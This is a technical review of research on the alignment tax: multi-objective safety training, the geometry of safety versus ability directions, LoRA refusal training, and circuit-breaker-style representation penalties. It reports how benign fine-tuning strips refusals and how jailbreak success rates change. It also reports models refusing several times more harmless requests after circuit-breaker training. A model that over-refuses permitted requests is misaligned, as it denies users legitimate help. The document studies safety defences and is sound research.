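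For the safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on the BeaverTails preference data. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts its weights. GPT-5.1 judged which model's responses were better, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. With equal weights, it won five of eight, with win rates from 47.0% to 71.1%. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, its lowest win rate was 43.4%.

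These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the number in the Safe RLHF evaluation that Chen and colleagues followed. With so few prompts, only a win rate above about 61% would be unlikely to arise by chance. Four of the eight comparisons at a weight of 0.8 exceed that threshold, as do two of the eight at equal weights.

RACO gave a better overall trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which were scored separately across five weightings. At high harmlessness weights, it was slightly less harmless than its rivals and much more helpful, which could just reflect a different balance between the two. All the methods used the same default training settings, but Chen and colleagues also tuned $c$, a setting the plain weighted sum doesn't have, for each type of model. They did not report a search over learning rates, and the safety experiments did not measure mathematics,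 knowledge or programming.

### GAPO and the length of the gradients

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, addresses MGDA's bias towards small gradients by rescaling them before looking for the shortest vector. In the simplest version, it scales each gradient to length 1. With two losses, the shortest vector then always lies exactly halfway between them, so GAPO takes the same step as a weighted sum with

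$$\lambda=\frac{\|g_m\|}{\|g_s\|},$$

recalculated at every step. To first order, this choice of $\lambda$ never raises either loss. Each scaled gradient has an inner product of $(1+\cos)/2$ with the step, which is zero only when the gradients are exactly opposed. For two losses, matching the lengths of the gradients is therefore enough to prevent first-order damage, with no projection.

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO on one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To save memory, they used only the gradients of the last layer. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94. These scores came from the reward models used in training, though GAPO also did better in a separate evaluation by GPT-4o.

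P-GAPO, a version of GAPO with adjustable weights, did mostly better than fixed weights on the two rewards when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8. But P-GAPO applies its weights to scaled gradients rather than raw rewards, so a weight of 0.4 isn't equivalent in the two methods. Testing only four settings per method also leaves wide gaps between points, which a finer search over fixed weights might fill.

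### Interference under equal weights

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested seven existing methods, including a plain weighted sum and MGDA, on three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity. On some models, every method improved some of these goals but failed to improve others or made them worse. Several methods quickly reduced accuracy while making answers shorter and clearer.

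They explain this with a rule about covariance. For a small training step that raises a combined score $s$ under a KL penalty, the average of reward $r_i$ changes by about

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,\,s)\big].$$

A goal improves if the answers that score well overall also tend to do well on that goal. Suppose a model is rewarded for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Half its answers are both short and clear, and the other half are neither. 20% of all its answers are right, and none of those are short or clear. Accuracy then has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of −0.1 with each of the other two rewards. With equal weights, its covariance with the total reward is 0.16 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.04, so accuracy falls. Doubling the weight on accuracy changes this to 0.32 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.12, so accuracy rises.

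Lu and Jiang's own method, CTWA, does much the same thing automatically. It raises the weight of any goal whose covariance with the training signal falls below a target, and it gave the most balanced results overall. During training on Qwen3, the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other two. A fixed weighted sum that favoured accuracy from the start might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang started all the weights equal and reported no search over weights or learning rates. The experiment therefore shows only that equal weights can fail, not that weighted sums fail in general.

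The cosines between the three gradients stayed mostly at or above zero, even on models where performance on some goals got worse. If the cosines were accurate, a small plain gradient step could not have caused that decline. Any of batch noise, the optimiser's rescaling or curvature could explain it.

### A fair test for safety losses

None of the three language-model papers compares its method with a full search over weights, learning rates and data mixtures at equal compute, and none trains on a safety loss and a general-ability loss together. The evidence for the projection methods OGPSA and NSPO has the same gap.

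A fair test would start from one capable model and train it on general data and safety data together. The weighted-sum runs would cover a wide range of $\lambda$, closely spaced learning rates and several kinds of general data, with the best settings rerun on several seeds. Each multi-gradient method would get the same total computing time, including the time spent tuning its own settings such as $c$. The evaluation would cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and resistance to jailbreaks.

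This is practical for refusal training. A grid of 54 runs like Huang and colleagues' ten-minute DirectRefusal run would take about nine hours on the same eight GPUs. Adding general data would make the grid take several times longer, but it would still be a small experiment by the field's standards.

To beat tuned weights, a multi-gradient method would have to reach a combination of safety and ability beyond the whole weighted-sum front, by more than the variation between seeds. The sweep would also show where such a gain might be possible. If a tiny change in $\lambda$ makes the trained model jump from very safe and weak to capable and unsafe, as in the example with $x=\pm0.96$, the front may have a bulge there, and a multi-gradient method could reach models that no weighting selects. If safety and ability change smoothly with $\lambda$, the method would probably add little.

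## Whether safety and ability use separate directions

NSPO, OGPSA and CAST look for changes that make a model safer without affecting its general ability. NSPO and OGPSA do this by projecting gradients, and CAST does it by choosing attention heads. All three methods assume that the directions that make a model safer lie mostly outside the directions that general ability depends on. If that is true, most of the alignment tax comes from how safety training is set up. Researchers have published evidence for and against this assumption, but they use "direction" to mean several different things.

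### Young's tax rate

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) formalises the premise using the activations at one layer of the network, a list of $d$ numbers. The safety direction $v$ is a vector of length 1, and activations further along it are safer. Each ability has its own direction $c$, the gradient of a score for that ability with respect to the activations, also scaled to length 1. Safety training shifts the activations by $\delta$, whose length is at most $B$. To first order, safety changes by $\Delta_S = v\cdot\delta$ and ability by $\Delta_C = c\cdot\delta$.

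The tax rate is the share of $v$'s squared length that lies in the subspace of the ability directions:

$$\tau = \|P_C\, v\|^2,$$

where $P_C$ projects onto that subspace. For a single ability at an angle $\alpha$ to the safety direction, this is $\cos^2\alpha$.

To find the best trade-off, split $\delta$ into a part along $c$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along $c$ has length $|\Delta_C|$, which leaves at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$ for the rest. The safety direction has a component $\cos\alpha$ along $c$ and $\sin\alpha$ perpendicular to it, so the largest possible safety gain is

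$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

The curve is part of an ellipse. Setting $\Delta_C$ to zero gives the safety gain available with no loss of ability, which is $B\sin\alpha$, or $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At 60 degrees the tax rate is 0.25 and this gain is $0.87B$, or 87% of the maximum for that budget. The earlier formula for projected gradients would give only 75% because it kept the learning rate fixed, whereas here the developer lengthens the projected step until it uses the whole budget.

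### The sign that squaring removes

The tax rate is a square, so it is the same whether the two directions help or oppose each other. The table uses $B=1$, and its last column gives the change in ability when the developer pursues safety alone by moving straight along $v$.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with ability fixed | Ability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
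| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the safety and ability directions are 60 degrees apart, a developer who holds ability fixed needlessly gives up 13% of the safety gain, because moving straight towards safety would also improve ability. The alignment tax appears only beyond 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, holding ability fixed gives 87% of the safety gain. Accepting an ability loss of 0.1 units raises that to 91%, while getting the full gain lowers ability by half a unit.

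At 0 degrees the formula reduces to $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and ability rise together. The hard case is 180 degrees, where ability falls as safety rises. Young instead describes angles near zero as the hard case, with ability falling almost one for one as safety rises. Predicting a loss from a measured tax rate therefore also requires the sign of $v\cdot c$.

Tax rates for single tasks can also understate the conflict when a developer wants to protect several tasks. Suppose the safety direction is (0, 1) and two mathematics tests have the directions (1, 0) and (0.954, 0.3). The tests' separate tax rates are 0 and 0.09. But the two test directions together span the whole plane, so the joint rate is 1, and no update can improve safety while holding both scores exactly constant.

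Young applies the same geometry to pairs of safety goals and concludes that holding an ability fixed can improve the trade-off between them. This is true only when gains are measured against each goal's own maximum. Absolute gains cannot improve, because adding a constraint never enlarges the set of models a developer can reach. For example, two perpendicular goals might have inner products of 0.5 and −0.5 with the ability. Fixing the ability then raises the best equal gain from 71% to 82% of the maximum, but it also lowers the maximum by 13%, so the absolute gain stays at $0.71B$.

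### The part that shrinks with width

A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap slightly. Young splits the tax rate accordingly:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d).$$

The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from abilities that overlap with safety because of the task itself, so it remains however wide the model is. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation: modelling the reader's beliefs, choosing an emotional framing and anticipating objections. The second part comes from crowding. If $m'$ unrelated abilities have random directions, this part averages $m'/d$. For 100 such abilities, that is about 0.098 at a width $d$ of 1,024 and 0.024 at 4,096. With no irreducible part, the share of the safety gain available without losing ability would rise from 95% to 99% between those widths, so crowding alone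 could hardly explain a large tax. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to the width, the crowding term doesn't shrink.

A laboratory could test this by measuring the tax rate of each task across a family of models of different widths. A rate that falls with width would suggest crowding, and one that levels off would suggest an irreducible overlap.

### What the theory leaves out

Young reports no experiments. The theory fits several earlier findings, but Young does not count them as evidence, since any theory in which the trade-off varies smoothly from full to none would fit them too. One of the fits is also doubtful. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but they tested only mathematics and science reasoning.

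The budget $B$ is another weak point, because Young derives it from the KL penalty in preference training. Plain supervised refusal training has no such penalty, and where one exists, it limits changes only on the training prompts. The theory also assumes that activations encode safety and ability as fixed linear directions, and Young says the results hold only near the starting model.

Young's most serious simplification is to use a single shift $\delta$, the average over prompts. A change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights moves the activations by a different amount for each prompt, $\delta(x)=J(x)\,\Delta\theta$. Good refusal training would move the activations a long way on a request for a nerve agent and hardly at all on a chemistry exercise. If training can do that, the two prompts may use the same directions without the model losing any ability in chemistry. An overlap that is irreducible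 in Young's sense therefore doesn't establish that every model of the class must lose ability.

### The Fisher-information account

Young's basic budget treats movement in every direction as equally expensive. The Fisher information matrix drops that assumption. It is the average, over prompts and the model's own answers, of the outer product of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with itself:

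$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

If a developer changes an aligned model's parameters by $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new answer distributions is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. This has the same form as the earlier curvature term, with $F$ in place of the Hessian, and the first-order term is again zero.

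*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this quantity to measure "alignment forgetting", the safety that a model loses when someone adapts it to new tasks. The updates that keep this forgetting below a limit $\epsilon$ form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions that affect alignment least. The paper defines the alignment tax as the performance on the new task that a developer gives up by staying inside the ellipsoid.

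For a task with gradient $g$, the largest first-order improvement inside the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{2\epsilon\, g^\top F^{-1} g}$. Suppose $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A task with gradient (0, 1) can improve by 1, while a task with gradient (1, 0) can improve by only 0.1.

Changing the measure of distance can also change the angle between two directions. For example, a safety direction along (1, 1) and an ability direction along (1, −1) are perpendicular, so the simple tax rate is zero. But with the same matrix as the budget, movement along the first axis uses up the budget so quickly that only the second axis is of much use, and the two directions are opposed along that axis. In coordinates rescaled so that equal movement in any direction uses the same amount of the budget, as in Young's extension of the theory, their cosine is −0.98 and the tax rate is 0.96.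 The safety gain available without reducing ability falls from 100% of the maximum to 20%.

Batra and colleagues tested their formula on Llama-3-8B across 30 tasks and report that predicted degradation accounted for 99.1% of the variation in actual degradation. Springer and colleagues, who derive the same quadratic form, found a less consistent relation. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and computed the quadratic score for two small models after fine-tuning on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for most of the datasets that made the models harmful, but not for one set of innocuous-looking instructions. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

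The quadratic is also never negative. It equals half the average squared inner product between the update and the gradients, so it counts every move away from the aligned model as damage. That is reasonable if the aligned model is already optimal for safety, but the formula cannot describe an update that improves safety. To apply it to the alignment tax, one would compute $F$ on general text and treat ability as what to preserve. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) obtains a matching formula for networks with frozen features, where training can completely avoid forgetting only if the two tasks use separate input directions.

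### How few directions refusal depends on

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the Fisher matrices for refusals and for answers to science questions. They kept the 64 strongest directions in each block of weights. The strongest direction held 49% of the total curvature in those 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. In one of the last layers, the figures were 72% and 22%.

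A skill that depends on few directions is easy to break. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, aligned models that had refused almost all harmful prompts answered up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and a random set. All three damaged safety to a similar degree, so gradient conflict was not the main cause. A fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining, which suggests the model could still recognise harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition.

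These results make it plausible that a small update can teach refusal. They don't show that the update would leave general ability intact, since ability could depend on the same few directions. The concentration may also result as much from the wording of refusals as from safety, because refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do, and similar answers have similar gradients.

### Refusal training with every parameter

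The losses that Huang and colleagues found in s1.1-32B came from full fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models with the same base model. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, the science test, followed by the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
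| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered the ability scores of LIMO32B and DeepSeek32B by about 15 points, compared with 23 for s1.1-32B. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points and made it slightly more harmful, so the original model was both safer and more capable. DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain, whose reasoning text came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text reduces ability less, though safety also improved less.

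### Two LoRA studies

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, whose rank-1 LoRA largely avoided this loss, also measured how full fine-tuning had changed the weights of their 14-billion-parameter model. In most layers the change had a stable rank of 40 to 100, so it was spread over at least that many directions. If one direction per matrix is enough for refusal, nearly all of this change was unnecessary. On the mathematics and science tests, they did equally well when they applied LoRA to one type of weight matrix in just 16 middle layers.

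Their theory explains how full fine-tuning can do harm even when the two tasks need completely separate directions. It describes a linear model that already performs a base task and then learns a second one. The second task's inputs contain a little random noise along the base task's directions. This noise is unrelated to the right answers, so the model fits the new data best when its weights along those directions are zero. Full fine-tuning, run to convergence, sets those weights to zero, and the model loses its ability to perform the base task.

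LoRA cannot afford to, because it has only $r$ directions to change. If the new task needs $r_{\text{ft}}$ of them, the loss on the base task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{D},$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions of the base task. With rank 8, a new task that needs one direction and a base task with 118 dimensions, the bound is 6% of $C$. With 15 dimensions it is 47%. The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it cannot be evidence that safety and reasoning do.

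Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three ordinary assistants in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. Their safety data was 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared full fine-tuning on this data, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples added, and LoRA on the safety data alone. In the table, jailbreak success is the percentage of prompts in one test set that got a harmful answer, and MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10.

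| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Full, safety data | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Full, safety data | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
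| LoRA, safety data | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| Full, safety data | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

The comparison is cleanest on Llama, where LoRA made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning did. Llama's MATH-500 score stayed at 45.6 with LoRA but fell to 32.6 with full fine-tuning, so at least most of that 13-point drop came from the training set-up. On Qwen, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on mixed data on every safety and ability test. But LoRA left Qwen and Mistral more open to jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on safety data did, and Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU.

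Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the models that collapsed to 9% and 6% were mostly failing to answer rather than showing lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless requests.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman think LoRA failed on an instruction-tuned model because instruction following has too few dimensions. Mou and colleagues' success also counts against this view, because their assistants are instruction-tuned too. The small size of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's model (1.5 billion parameters) or the choice of tests may better explain the failure.

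### What an overlap of 0.1 means

Mou and colleagues attribute their results to LoRA putting safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the original model uses. To measure this, they compared each weight matrix $W_0$ with the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to it. They found the eight input directions that each amplifies most (its top singular vectors), computed all 64 inner products between the two sets, and recorded the largest. In the matrices where this largest value was highest, it was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

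The difference is large, but the low figure is only weak evidence that safety and ability use separate directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such matrices, most with 4,096 inputs. If the directions of $\Delta W$ were random, the largest of more than 14,000 inner products would be about 0.06. LoRA's updates therefore look roughly unrelated to the eight strongest directions of the original weights. But the model's abilities may depend on any of the thousands of other directions, and no update can be perpendicular to all of those.

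Two further measurements are more persuasive. LoRA changed the weights by a larger total amount than full fine-tuning in most layers yet did less damage, so the size of the weight change cannot explain the difference in damage. LoRA also shifted the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Young's average leaves out this prompt-dependent change, which is close to what a developer wants from safety training.

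Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA corrections on finance and on code. Both overlapped more with the original weights and reduced general performance more than the safety correction did. With only three domains, this is at most weak evidence that greater overlap goes with a greater loss of performance.

### Four experiments against separate subspaces

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning throughout. Their main candidate was the alignment update, the difference between a released assistant's weights and those of its base model, which methods such as SafeLoRA also use.

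In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each assistant on mathematics problems, and separately on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment update. These directions contained equal shares of the two updates, whereas a safety subspace should contain a larger share of the harmful one. For both mathematics and harmfulness, keeping the strongest directions preserved more of the update's effect than keeping random ones. They conclude that these directions are generally powerful and have no special connection to safety.

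Their scores for individual models suggest a slightly different interpretation. The table shows the percentage of each update's full effect on mathematics accuracy or harmfulness that remained when they kept half of the directions.

| Model | Mathematics, strongest half | Mathematics, random half | Harmfulness, strongest half | Harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57 | 43 | 69 | 35 |
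| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36 | 27 | 49 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29 | 14 | 44 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52 | 39 | 56 | 43 |
| Llama-2 7B | 60 | 50 | 52 | 25 |

The advantage of the strongest directions was 9 to 15 points for mathematics and 13 to 34 points for harmfulness, and in four models it was clearly larger for harmfulness. These figures are rough, because the scores have only two decimals and the two scales are not strictly comparable. Still, they are consistent with a partial connection to safety.

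The second experiment used mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions, hoping to remove the harm and keep the mathematical ability, but harmfulness and accuracy both fell. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness by about the same amount and lowered accuracy less.

The third experiment compared the main subspaces of the updates directly. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, although a shared safety subspace should have made the harmful and alignment updates the closest pair. This may be partly because the mathematical and harmful fine-tuning runs both started from the assistant, while the alignment update started from the base model.

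The fourth experiment compared activations on mathematics prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics prompts.

### Limits of the negative result

The alignment update is a poor candidate for a pure safety direction because it contains everything the model learned after pretraining. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, it raised accuracy on school mathematics from 21% to 47%, so its strongest directions, unsurprisingly, also help with mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by tuning base models on safe answers alone, but the models remained largely unsafe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2 7B's score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released assistant scores 1.74.

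Their overlap measure also squares its inner products, so it ignores sign, as Young's tax rate does. An update and its reverse have identical subspaces. The same problem can arise with activations. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups use the same two axes in the same proportions, so their overlap is complete. But the second number is positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one, so a model could use its sign to decide when to refuse.

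*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives another reason why a search could miss a real safety subspace. When a model packs many features into few dimensions, searching the activations directly leaves an error that never disappears. The paper proves that the error can become arbitrarily small if one first separates the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. The proof assumes an idealised model of how activations arise.

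### Whether the studies contradict each other

The two papers agree on full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues found that its updates overlap heavily with the original weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that its updates for different purposes overlap heavily with one another. Mou and colleagues also report low overlap for LoRA. Ponkshe and colleagues did not train with LoRA, so they have no result that conflicts with this.

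The two groups also asked different questions. Mou and colleagues started with a capable assistant and asked whether training could add safety with little loss of ability. Ponkshe and colleagues started with a finished update, trained on both mathematics and harmful examples, and asked whether a linear filter could separate the two effects. A safety update with little effect on ability can exist even if nobody can extract one from a mixed update. The LoRA scores are good evidence that such an update exists for refusal, whichever account of its geometry is right. Ponkshe and colleagues' negative results apply most directly to methods like SafeLoRA, and they fit its uneven record in independent tests.

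The alignment tax depends on how the safety update changes the model's outputs on general text, with the sign included and each direction weighted by its effect. None of these overlaps measures that. An update with low overlap by Mou and colleagues' measure could still do harm by moving along a sensitive direction outside the top eight, and an update with high overlap could do no harm. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which tests methods that steer a model by editing its activations as it runs, similarly found that more overlap with ability directions tended to go with larger losses of ability, but that the geometry alone could not determine which methods were acceptable.

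*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) suggests a more direct test. It finds that forcing LoRA updates to be perpendicular helps very little when the tasks already use nearly perpendicular subspaces. If refusal and general ability use such subspaces, adding a projection such as OGPSA's to LoRA refusal training should barely change the ability scores. A clear improvement would mean that LoRA's updates still overlap with directions that general ability uses.

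## Penalties on internal representations

Unlike refusal training, a representation penalty constrains a model's activations and does not specify what the model should output. A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, but the model still has to pass through some internal state that produces the harmful answer. A penalty that disrupts this state might therefore stop attacks that were not in the training data.

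### What a loss at one layer changes

A penalty on the activation $h$ at one layer has zero gradient for the parameters of the layers above it, because those layers do not affect $h$. The penalty therefore changes only that layer and those below it, whereas a loss on the output sends gradients to every layer. Under the penalty, the upper layers receive altered activations that they were not trained to handle, and the model may produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

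The penalty can also affect prompts that nobody meant to penalise. Take a layer that computes $h = Wk$ from an input $k$, and let $u$ be the gradient of the penalty with respect to $h$ on a harmful prompt. One step changes $W$ by $-\eta\, u k^\top$, so the activation of another prompt, with input $k'$, changes by

$$\delta h' = -\eta\,(k\cdot k')\,u.$$

This is the overlap between Jacobians described earlier, for a single matrix. For example, suppose three input features represent a mention of methamphetamine, a request for instructions and a question about health. A request for a recipe has the input (1, 1, 0), and a question about what the drug does to the body has (1, 0, 1). The recipe request's inner product with itself is 2 and its inner product with the health question is 1, so the health question's activation moves in the same direction as the recipe request's, but half as far. A request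 to translate a poem has none of the three features, so its activation doesn't move.

Changing only the second column of $W$, as in the NSPO example, would avoid this damage because it would move the recipe request but not the health question. However, the loss does not steer gradient descent towards that solution unless it also penalises moving the health question.

### Representation rerouting

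The circuit breakers described earlier use a loss that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call representation rerouting. Let $a$ be the original model's activation on a text and $h$ the trained model's. The loss on harmful text and the loss on harmless text are

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a,h)\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h-a\|.$$

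At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}.$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ was 10, so the weight on the harmful term fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on the retain term rose from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues used no next-token loss, so the retain term took the place of the main loss. They applied the penalty at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA corrections in layers 0 to 20, leaving the top third of the network unchanged. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

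The gradient of the cosine with respect to $h$ has length $\sin\varphi/\|h\|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the old and new activations. For an activation of length 1, this is 0.5 at 30 degrees, 0.87 at 60 degrees and almost 1 just short of 90 degrees. The maximum in the formula makes the gradient drop to zero as soon as the two activations are orthogonal. Otherwise, the gradient would keep pushing them apart until they pointed in opposite directions.

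Once the harmful activations have all turned by at least 90 degrees, the penalty's gradient is zero, so it cannot conflict with any other gradient. The retain term can then repair the harmless activations without interference from the penalty, until a repair turns a harmful activation back below 90 degrees. Switching off the penalty doesn't undo the damage it has already done, which is a good reason to give the retain term more weight late in training.

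The cosine also does not depend on the activations' length. Zou and colleagues observed that activations on harmful text often grew much longer once the circuit breaker had taken effect, although no term in the loss rewarded this.

### A penalty without a floor

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, proposed a penalty, RepBend, that never switches off. Its main terms are

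$$\tfrac12\,\|h-a\|_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,\|h-a\|_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where the subscripts show which texts each distance comes from. The gradient of the unsafe term has length $\alpha$ however far the activation has already moved.

Suppose one parameter $w$ moves the harmful activations by $w$ and the harmless ones by $0.4w$. The two terms then add up to $(0.2-\alpha)\,|w|$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 the model doesn't change, but with $\alpha$ at 0.3 the parameter grows without limit and moves the harmless activations too. No value of $\alpha$ gives a moderate result, whereas a penalty with a floor would stop moving the harmful activations once they had moved far enough.

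RepBend includes two more terms. One pulls the activations on unsafe prompts towards each other, so that the model refuses consistently, and the other is a KL penalty on safe text. Yousefpour and colleagues report up to 95% fewer successful attacks with negligible loss of ability, so the lack of a lower bound need not ruin the model in a short run where other terms constrain it. The lack of a bound doesn't clearly make the model safer either. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compared RepBend with circuit breakers in six attack configurations. RepBend had the lower attack success rate in five of them on HarmBench, but in only three on StrongReject.

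Results also depend on where the penalty moves the activations. On Mistral-7B, Zou and colleagues tried the loss from RMU, an erasure method that pushes activations towards a distant random point. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. The same loss failed to converge on Llama.

### Ability scores and refusals of harmless requests

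The table gives Zou and colleagues' main results. Attack success is the average over nine attacks and plain harmful requests. MT-Bench is out of 10, and everything else is a percentage.

| Test | Mistral, original | Mistral, rerouted | Llama, original | Llama, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
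| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The largest loss of ability was about two points on HellaSwag. Refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled on Llama, but from a low base. The WildChat requests come from ordinary conversations, most of which share few features with harmful ones.

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with circuit breakers retrained on examples of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. It uses four tests of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average share of these harmless requests refused, followed by the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn jailbreak.

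| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4 / 58.5 | 34.8 / 16.5 | 14.8 / 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 / 76.0 | 31.1 / 15.5 | 11.9 / 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 / 70.0 | 45.6 / 15.0 | 19.8 / 16.0 |

Circuit breakers made all three models refuse roughly three to four times as many harmless requests, but the models' mathematics and programming scores stayed within about 1.3 points of their original values. The extra refusals occur on prompts that share features with harmful text, as in the methamphetamine example, so an evaluation limited to mathematics and general knowledge would not detect them.

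X-Boundary adds a loss that makes the activations of refusals orthogonal to those of borderline harmless requests. It also puts such requests in the retain set. On Llama, this removed 20 of the 25 percentage points that circuit breakers had added to the refusal rate, with almost no change in the success of the three attacks tested. Most of the extra refusals therefore came from the training set-up rather than from a necessary trade-off with robustness. On the other two models, attack success rose by up to four percentage points, so part of the improvement there could reflect such a trade-off. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new loss and how much from the borderline examples.

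More separation between safe and harmful activations isn't always better. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for diagnosing model safety, found an unusually large distance between them in Gemma-3-27B-IT and linked it to poor judgement of borderline requests. The link is only a correlation, and raw distances depend on the scale of a model's activations, so they are hard to compare between models.

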